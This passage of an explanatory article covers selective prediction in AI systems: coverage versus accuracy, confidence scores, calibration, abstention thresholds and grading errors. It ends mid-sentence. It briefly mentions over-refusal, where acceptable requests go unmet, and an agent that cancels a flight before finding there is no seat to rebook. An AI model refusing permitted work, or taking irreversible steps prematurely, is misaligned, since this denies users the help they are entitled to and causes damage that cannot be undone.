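# The tradeoff between coverage and accuracy in AI systems: when to answer, abstain, refuse, escalate or stop

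## What is the tradeoff between coverage and accuracy?

The tradeoff between coverage and accuracy is the relation between how many cases an automated system handles and how often it is right about them. A system that is allowed to decline hard cases can be more accurate on the rest, but the declined cases are left undone or handed to someone else. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, points out that a standard machine-learning model returns a prediction for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. A model that can decline still saves labour if people only have to deal with the few cases it leaves.

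### The basic terms

Suppose a post-office machine reads the handwritten addresses on 90 out of 100 envelopes and leaves the other ten for a clerk. Its *coverage*, the share of cases it handles itself, is 90%. If it misreads three of the 90, its *selective risk*, the error rate among the cases it handles, is about 3.3%. The ten envelopes left for the clerk don't count toward selective risk, even if the machine would have read them all correctly.

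The machine needs a way to choose which ten envelopes to decline. Usually it gives each reading a *confidence score*, a number meant to be higher when the reading is more likely to be right, and declines whenever the score falls below a *threshold*. Someone who hangs washing outside only if the forecast gives at least a 70% chance of a dry day is also using a threshold. Each threshold produces one pair of coverage and selective risk, called an *operating point*, such as the machine's 90% coverage and 3.3% selective risk. With a stricter threshold, it might read only 70 envelopes and misread one. Plotting selective risk at every level of coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*.

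El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write the two quantities as averages over all the cases the system might meet:

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}$$

Here *f* is the model, *X* a case and *Y* its true answer. The selection function *g* is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it declines, and the loss *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Dividing by the coverage removes the declined cases from the error rate.

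A system can decline in several ways. *Abstention* means not answering because the answer would probably be wrong, as when a passer-by admits to not knowing the way to the station instead of guessing. *Refusal* means objecting to the request itself. For example, a locksmith who could easily open a door won't do it for a customer who cannot show any right to enter. *Deferral* means passing the case to another decision maker, as a family doctor does when sending a patient to a cardiologist. This is usually called *escalation* when the case goes to a human with authority over the system, much as a cashier calls the manager to approve a large refund. Tasks with many steps also need a *stopping rule* for when to end, pause or give up, such as climbers' agreement to turn round at two o'clock, however near the summit is.

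The literature does not distinguish between these words. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, whether because the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge or a reply could do harm. The narrower senses are still useful because the passer-by and the locksmith decline for very different reasons.

### Ten questions

Suppose a model has a candidate answer to each of ten questions, with confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Assume these confidences are *calibrated*, meaning that 80% of the answers the model gives at confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. The expected number of correct answers is then the sum of the confidences on the questions it answers.

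| Rule | Coverage | Expected right | Expected wrong | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 70% |
| Answer above 0.5 | 70% | 5.8 | 1.2 | about 83% |
| Answer above 0.75 | 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Answer above 0.92 | 20% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 95% |

Accuracy rises with each step down the table, but so does the number of right answers lost for each error avoided. Dropping the three least certain questions gives up 1.2 right answers to prevent 1.8 wrong ones, or about two thirds of a right answer per error avoided. Dropping the next two gives up 1.3 right answers to prevent 0.7 wrong ones, or nearly two per error. The last step gives up 2.6 right answers to prevent 0.4 wrong ones, or 6.5 per error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and a threshold can be calculated from that comparison. A customer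 who will accept no more than 2% errors would get no answers from this model, because even its most certain answers are wrong 5% of the time.

### Another threshold or a better curve

The rows of the table differ only in the threshold; the model makes the same predictions with the same scores in each. Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve, and choosing a point on the curve is a value judgment. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) demonstrates this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network was right about 93.5% of the time when it classified every image. With an error limit of 5%, it classified 96% of the test images, and with a limit of 1%, it classified about 79%.

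A better curve is a technical gain, giving fewer errors at the same coverage or more coverage at the same error rate. In the same paper, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The first score was the network's highest output value. The second measured how much the output varied over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. At 60% coverage, the network misclassified 10% of the accepted images with the first score and more than 20% with the second. The first score is therefore better at that coverage, however one weighs errors against abstentions.

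*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real accuracy-coverage curves with an ideal one, in which the system accepts all its correct predictions before any incorrect ones. If the model is right on a share *a* of all cases, the ideal accuracy is 100% up to coverage *a*, and *a* divided by the coverage beyond that. A model that is right on 70% of questions would therefore ideally have 100% accuracy at 70% coverage. The ten-question model has 83%, 17 points below the ideal, even though its confidences are perfectly calibrated.

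Some of that gap may be permanent, since some outcomes cannot be predicted from the input. Another part comes from how the score ranks the cases. Rabanser and Papernot show that, contrary to a common belief, rescaling confidences to make them better calibrated does little for the curve, because it rarely changes their order. If all ten confidences in the example are halved, a threshold of 0.25 gives the same result as 0.5 did before. Improving the curve requires a score that ranks different cases lowest, and finding such scores is a separate research problem.

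A single accuracy figure doesn't show how much human review a system needs to reach a higher accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a CT scan. At full coverage, with no human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To raise the combined accuracy of system and reviewers to 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%.

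### Why declining at random does not help

If the ten-question model tosses a coin before each answer and abstains on tails, it gives five answers on average. Its expected errors fall by half, from 3.0 to 1.5, but so do its expected right answers, from 7.0 to 3.5. It is still right on 70% of the questions it answers, so the risk-coverage curve for the coin is a flat line at 30%. A threshold of 0.75 also gives five answers, but with only 0.5 expected errors.

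Withholding answers by coin toss would still look good on one common measure, the hallucination rate, which counts false answers as a share of all questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this objection, using random withholding to show that the rate can drop without any single decision improving. Comparing systems at *matched coverage*, where they answer the same share of cases, avoids this problem, as does comparing the area under the whole curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies scientific reasoning, reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage because someone might actually run the system at those levels.

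Real systems seldom choose at random which problems to attempt, but their choices can be surprisingly close to random. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to choose, before attempting a problem, between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. One of these models chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8% of the set (at least once in five attempts). Although these rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its individual choices were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had never delegated.

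### From the reject option to language models

The theory began with machines for reading print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) posed the problem of recognising characters blurred by worn printing or by noise in the reading device in two ways. The first put a weight on the consequences of each decision and minimised the expected loss. The second fixed the share of characters that the machine could reject and looked for the lowest error rate at that share, which amounts to finding a point on the best possible risk-coverage curve. Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejection and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. In practice, this means that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the largest of them is the best score to compare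 with the threshold, as Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Leveraging Data to Say No*.

Engineers called this the "reject option", and for decades they mostly worked on adding it to different types of classifier. El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the subject its current terms, "selective classification" and "risk-coverage trade-off", in 2010. Chow's solutions had assumed that the designer knew the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what a system could guarantee from only a finite set of examples, and they separated the combinations of risk and coverage that some learning method can achieve from those that none can.

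Any system can avoid errors by declining every case. Their results show that a system can also guarantee zero errors while still answering some cases, if the data has no noise and the number of candidate rules is finite. The system answers only where every rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer, and the share of cases it must decline shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With infinitely many candidate rules, a system may have to decline every case to guarantee zero errors. This happens for some distributions of data even when the rules are classifiers that separate two classes by a straight boundary.

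Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. In earlier work on neural networks, the user had to specify one penalty for an error and another for a rejection. They considered this unrealistic in many applications, such as deciding the penalty for an autopilot that disengages, and let the user set a target error rate instead. Their method uses labelled examples to find a threshold for an already trained network that keeps the true error below the target with high probability. They tested it on ImageNet, counting a prediction as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They could guarantee an error of 2% with 99.9% probability while covering almost 60% of the images.

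Researchers have since applied these definitions to language models almost unchanged. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use the same selector, coverage and selective risk for models that answer multiple-choice questions. Free text is harder to handle. As Sarkar and colleagues observe, an image classifier assigns probabilities to a fixed list of labels, whereas captions have no such list and several different ones may be correct.

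### Four settings, one vocabulary

Language models also decline for reasons that Chow's reading machine never had. The same few terms can describe at least four settings.

| Setting | What the system declines | What counts as an error | What declining costs | Who bears that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | A question it would probably get wrong | A false answer | A right answer withheld, a search elsewhere | The person asking |
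| Refusals | A request it judges harmful or forbidden | Help with a harmful request | *Over-refusal*: an acceptable request goes unmet | Users with legitimate purposes |
| Escalation | Sole responsibility for a case | A wrong decision that no human checked | Reviewers' time, delay | The organisation, and whoever is waiting |
| Agent stopping | The remaining steps, or one risky action | A wrong result, or an action that should not have happened | An unfinished task, an interruption | The person who set the task |

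An *agent*, in the last row, is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a booking service. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) covers the simplest case, in which a language model stops partway through a chain of reasoning once its expected success falls below the value of stopping. Continuing past that point wastes computation and risks a wrong answer. Agents that act on the world can do more damage. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a flight and rebook, cancelled first, and only then found that there was no suitable seat.

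There are three reasons to doubt that the four rows describe a single problem. First, the same score may not suit every row. For factual answers it should track the chance of being right, but a model may be able to carry out a request it ought to refuse, and Wen and colleagues note that fit with human values is hard to express as model confidence. Second, escalated cases still count towards the results. The 76% in the clinical audits measures the system and its reviewers together, so it is not one minus the selective risk. Third, an agent that cancels a flight and then apologises has not declined the action, regardless of how its last message is worded.

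Measurement has also been uneven. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that researchers can tell when agents pause too often but have no systematic way to tell when agents proceed without sufficient grounds. Liu and colleagues built their test to catch both faults. It pairs each task an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one it should not. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

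On the other side, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that small models' internal representations of declining over ambiguity, ignorance and harm partly overlap. That is suggestive, but a shared mechanism for declining would not make the errors or their consequences comparable. Whether the mapping holds depends on the evidence from each setting. It holds to the extent that some score can rank cases by their chance of going wrong and the system declines before the damage is done.

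## How does a system tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong?

A confidence threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones only if right answers tend to get higher confidence scores. Language models have no single obvious confidence score, so engineers build one from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, its judgement of its own answer, repeated attempts at the same question, or its internal activity. These signals differ greatly in how well they identify errors.

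### Ranking and calibration

A score *ranks* well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. Calibration is a separate property, usually measured by the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, you group answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

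A confidence score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them without being well calibrated. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that gets half its questions right. If every answer scores 0.5, the scores are perfectly calibrated but give no reason to decline one answer rather than another. If every right answer scores 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25, the calibration error is 0.25, but declining every answer that scores below 0.5 removes every error. The user does have to know where to set the threshold, because at 0.9 the system would never answer.

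Rescaling a model's probabilities can improve their calibration without making them better at identifying wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were right. The model's probabilities averaged 97%. Rescaling them brought the average down to 53% and cut the calibration error from 0.442 to 0.157, but the AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, fell slightly from 0.644 to 0.623. Better calibration still helps a user choose a threshold.

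### What the signals need

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities computed while writing the answer | Their sum or average, on a logarithmic scale | Almost nothing, but many commercial services hide them |
| P(True) | The question, the answer and a request to judge it | The probability of the reply "True" | One more pass through the model |
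| Stated confidence | A request for a number | A number from 0 to 100 | A few more words |
| Agreement | Several answers to the same question | The share of the commonest answer, or the spread of meanings | Often 5 to 50 answers, plus a comparison of their meanings |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | A small classifier's estimate that the answer is right | Labelled training answers and access to the model's internals; little after that |

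### Token probabilities and self-checks

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter B can be used directly as the confidence in option B. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in different ways. As Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all the same answer. The probability of any one wording is therefore a poor measure of confidence in the answer.

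Language models also assign high probabilities to fluent falsehoods. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) measured the average probability per token in answers by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The average was about 0.90 for right answers and 0.86 for the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Even the model's admissions of ignorance had high probabilities, because they were fluent too.

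*P(True)* shifts the question from the wording to the answer. The system shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probabilities of the two possible replies before the model writes either:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{“True”})}{p(\text{“True”}) + p(\text{“False”})}$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

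Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether this second pass is worth making by comparing it with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, on five open models and two multiple-choice tests. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the self-check cut the error at 80% coverage from 0.369 to 0.271. The model was right on 60.2% of the questions, so even a perfect ranking would have left an error of about 0.248 at that coverage. The self-check therefore achieved about four fifths of the possible reduction.

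The self-check helped much less on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Qwen-7B's error at 80% coverage fell only from 0.444 to 0.395, whereas a perfect ranking would have lowered it to 0.339. With an error rate of at most 10%, the self-check raised the share of questions the system could answer on ARC-Challenge from 0.9% to 46.3%, but the share on TruthfulQA stayed below 0.5%.

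Some models did worse with the self-check than without it. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of TinyLlama-1.1B fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so it usually rated wrong answers above right ones. The AUROC of a DeepSeek model about the size of Qwen-7B fell from 0.614 to 0.494, so size alone doesn't explain which models benefit. For Qwen-1.5B, rewording the self-check changed the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod suggests that a self-check may catch a slip in fragile reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. This is plausible because whatever produced a misconception in the answer is still present during the check, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish it.

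Another method, which needs no second pass, is to add up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them. On ARC-Challenge, this gave Qwen-7B an error of 0.235 at 80% coverage, which is below the 0.248 that a perfect ranking of the original answers would allow. This is possible only because the summed score also selects different answers, more of which are right. Part of the apparent improvement in the confidence signal therefore comes from better answers. The distinction between the two also matters when developers train models to abstain.

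Phalod's numbers come from small models choosing from fixed options, so they don't predict how well a current large model checks itself. The quality of self-checks can also vary within a single model. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) improved Qwen3-1.7B's self-checks on mathematics problems by inserting a countdown from 50 to 1 before the verdict, which gave the model extra computation without any visible reasoning. They also found that the usefulness of the self-check score depended on how the system used it, such as to pick the single best candidate or to weight a vote.

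### Stated confidence

Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage, including commercial models that don't reveal their internal probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 four-option questions. Some questions needed exact arithmetic, and others had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The paper used the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

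Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated confidences were either near 25% or above 80%, and many of its high-confidence answers were wrong. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, though newer models did not always beat older ones. The Brier score reflects accuracy and ranking as well as calibration.

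Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on reading values from charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro stated nearly the same average confidence (97.9% and 97.8%), but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84.3%. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol but stated an average confidence of only 89.3%. A shared confidence threshold of 95% would filter these models' answers very differently for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Sánchez also had agents search a folder of financial documents for answers to 41 harder questions, and reports that they expressed the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

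### Agreement between repeated answers

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and gives Paris seven times, Rome twice and Lyon once. Its agreement score is 0.7. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here *p* is the share of answers with meaning *c*. The ten answers have an entropy of about 0.80. It would be 0 if they all had the same meaning and about 2.30 if each had a different one.

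Counting the different meanings among a system's answers, rather than the different wordings, requires a second model to compare them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) groups two answers if a language model trained to recognise implication finds that each implies the other. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) draws 20 answers per question and uses GPT-4o to compare up to 190 pairs of them.

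All this work measures the model's uncertainty, but a model can give a false answer with high confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, against 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that drew fifteen answers to each question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that all fifteen samples repeated.

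High agreement among a model's sampled answers is weak grounds for accepting an answer automatically. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the correlation between agreement and correctness stayed below 0.6 in all twelve combinations of model and test. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* cites a result in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on a graduate-level science test when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Shuffling the answer options showed that some of this agreement was on a position in the list rather than an answer.

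On newer models, one stated number can beat ten samples. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares the two signals on the same questions:

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement of ten | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.117 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.734 | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
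| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.749 | 0.025 | 0.090 |

Agreement ranked answers better than stated confidence did only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the four models. One possible reason is that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* found, so further samples repeat a mistake instead of exposing it. But stated confidence isn't always reliable either. In another comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Sonnet 4.6 had a low calibration error of 0.059 but an AUROC of only 0.696.

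### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, to estimate whether an answer is right. To train one, researchers collect the model's answers, label each right or wrong, and fit the classifier to predict the label from that answer's activations. Subramani and colleagues average the activations over the words of an answer and train a separate probe for each layer.

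Confidence signals can be scored by how useful the resulting decisions are across all thresholds for accepting an answer. A signal that always accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones scores 1. For tool calls, where a model has to request the right function with the right inputs, raw token probabilities averaged 0.53 over six models, and the best probe of the models' internals averaged 0.88. Recalibrating the raw probabilities achieved much of that gain without using the model's internals, reaching 0.78. On summaries of scientific papers, recalibration reached 0.77 and the best probe 0.78.

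A probe's predictions may also rely on the question rather than the model's internal state. If a question mentions a recent year, the model will probably get it wrong, and a classifier can learn that from the text alone. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that saw only features of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, access to the activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, it added 21 to 25 points on two collections of factual questions, and most of the advantage remained when Kazei applied the probe to a different collection without retraining.

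That difference may come from training. Llama 3's developers trained the model to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe nothing similar. Whatever the cause, a probe's high accuracy on one model is little evidence that a probe will be accurate on another.

### An internal switch between answering and declining

All these signals are scores that an engineer computes. A model that declines to answer without an external threshold must have some internal mechanism for doing so. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They decomposed the model's activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affect one another.

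Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question. When the question was which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for a known entity or known answer suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the question was about Michael Batkin, the model apologised that it had no record of such a person. The researchers then artificially strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, and the model answered, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

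The switch can also fail when researchers don't interfere with it. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the features that would have led the model to decline. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model responded that it could not confidently name a paper. In effect, the mechanism used the familiarity of a name as a confidence score for facts about the person. That score ranks answers poorly when the person is famous but the model hasn't learned the relevant details.

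Lindsey and colleagues caution that they found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked were much stronger than the features' natural activity. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other work supports the existence of such a switch. Ferrando and colleagues had already found features in Gemma 2, a small open model, that recognise known entities and suppress refusals. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up in several languages, finds that the mechanism operates even when the model has its facts wrong. In Arabic, for example, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

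Kazei's results from November 2026 suggest that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and declines when a cue in the question triggers a refusal, which complicates the idea that declining is the default. The model declined 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two thirds of those wrong. Kazei found no distinct feature for making things up. Made-up answers looked more like the model's ordinary way of answering, with a fact missing.

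Kazei could also make Qwen3-1.7B start every reply as a refusal by pushing its internal state in one direction, but only about a third of those replies ended up refusing, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state produced the same proportion of refusals. Pushing the state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control how a reply begins, not whether the model has the fact.

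### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text and then *post-train* it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the first stage should produce calibration. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answers, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should remove the discrepancy. This argument works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

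The theory implies that calibration may fail after post-training that rewards preferred answers, because this training no longer penalises miscalibration. It may also fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model can't predict its answer before it starts. More than 650 evaluations, on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely supported these predictions. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at every size when confidence was measured by agreement among 50 sampled answers. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family, a version trained only to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences between answers did not. Base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics were *under*confident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often only slightly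 more common than the next.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.2%, while the calibration error of its token probabilities rose from 0.040 to 0.137. All six models showed the same pattern. Most of the increase in calibration error came from post-training itself, and the chat format added a little.

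Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers elicited confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating reduced the calibration error without retraining.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes such effects to developers training for what they measure, which generally doesn't include calibration. Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.025 on one set of questions, so the damage isn't inevitable. It also matters less for abstention than it may seem, because a developer with labelled examples can choose a threshold that corrects for uniform overconfidence. These experiments measure calibration,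 so they don't show how much post-training harms the ranking.

### When the grading is wrong

Calculating an AUROC or calibration error requires a person or program to judge which answers were right. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows how faulty grading can make a system decline to answer too often. Two models answered open-ended questions and stated their confidence. The researchers considered several rules for turning the stated confidence into a final score, such as leaving it unchanged or rescaling it to fit graded examples. They chose the rules with the best Brier scores when answers were graded by *exact match*. This common automatic method counts an answer as right only if it matches an entry in a list of reference answers.

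On 141 test answers, exact match marked as wrong 42% of the answers that human annotators judged correct, often because the wording differed or the list was incomplete. It marked no wrong answers as correct. The chosen rules beat the raw stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored with the exact-match labels, but were 0.103 points worse when scored with the human labels. At a threshold of 0.8, for every 100 answers, they accepted 57.4 fewer correct ones than the raw confidence did and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones.

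An equation explains the reversal. Let Δ be the difference in Brier score between rules *a* and *b*, with negative values favouring *a*:

$$\Delta_{\text{grader}} - \Delta_{\text{human}} = -2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{a,i} - p_{b,i})(s_i - Y_i)$$

For each answer *i*, *p* is the confidence that a rule assigns, *s* is the grader's label, *Y* is the human label and *w* is the answer's weight. In one case, a rescaled rule gave a correct answer a confidence of 0.72, while the raw confidence was 1.00. The grader, exact match, marked the answer wrong, so the label error *s* − *Y* was −1 and the term, before weighting by *w*, was −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (−1) = −0.56. This mistake favoured the rescaled rule, which would decline the correct answer at a threshold of 0.8. Exact match erred only by rejecting correct answers, so its mistakes all favoured lower confidence and added up instead of cancelling.

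The effect was smaller when Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure on 255 new questions. The chosen rule was only 0.017 Brier points worse by human labels, and the uncertainty range included zero. So not every dataset shows a reversal as large as the first, but the equation holds for any grader. Feng and colleagues also built a grader that looks up independent evidence when an answer doesn't match the reference list. On new answers, its average error over correct and incorrect answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight conventional graders, because it rejected fewer correct answers.

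## How should the threshold be chosen?

If a system's confidence score is a calibrated probability and the designer can quantify how bad a wrong answer is, a short calculation called *Chow's rule* gives the best threshold. Designers who can't quantify this often limit the error rate or the number of declined cases instead.

### Pricing the errors

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the *error penalty*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Abstaining earns nothing, so answering is better when that amount is above zero, which means

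$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

Applied to the ten questions of the opening example, with confidences from 0.95 down to 0.3, the expected scores are:

| Questions answered | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
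|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | −20.0 |
| The seven most confident | 5.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 | −5.0 |
| The five most confident | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| The two most confident | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With *L* = 3, answering everything earns 7.0 points for right answers and loses 9.0 for wrong ones, for a total of −2.0. Answering only the five most confident questions earns 4.5 and loses 1.5, for a total of 3.0. Each of the four rows in the table has the highest total for one of the penalties.

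Abstaining may also gain or lose points. If an abstention scores *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*L* + *a*)/(1 + *L*). *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) gives the same threshold as the gap in value between abstaining and being wrong, divided by the gap between being right and being wrong. If each abstention loses 0.4 points and *L* is 3, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65, and the system should also answer the question at 0.7. If each abstention gains 0.4 points, perhaps because a clerk then deals with the question, the threshold rises to 0.85 and the question at 0.8 goes to the clerk. The value given to abstaining has to allow for the clerk's mistakes.

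Withholding a right answer can also be worse than withholding a wrong one. Subramani and colleagues therefore use four values, one for each combination of right or wrong and given or withheld. Let *b* be the gain from giving a right answer instead of withholding it, and *c* the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of giving it. The threshold is *c*/(*b* + *c*). If withholding a right answer scores −1 and the other values stay as they were for *L* = 3, *b* is 2 and *c* is 3, so the threshold is 0.6. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two gains, so the designer doesn't need to find all four values.

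Under Chow's rule, a system scores better than one that never answers only if its accuracy when it answers is above *t*. Ravikumar applied this test to published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The most accurate, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 42.7% of the questions right and 48.1% wrong. With an error penalty of 1, it scored −5.4 points per 100 questions, while never answering would have scored 0.

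### Limiting the errors or the workload

The harm from a wrong answer and the burden of an abstention may have no common unit. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient's health, while a referral takes an hour of a specialist's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares assigning a numerical penalty to abstention with two alternatives that don't require one. One is to answer as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them within a set limit. The other is to make as few errors as possible while declining no more than a set share of cases.

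All three methods can lead to the same decisions. For the ten questions, a penalty of 3, an error limit of 10% and a rule to decline no more than half the questions all select the five most confident. But suppose the two easiest questions, both at 0.95, go elsewhere, and the system receives only the other eight:

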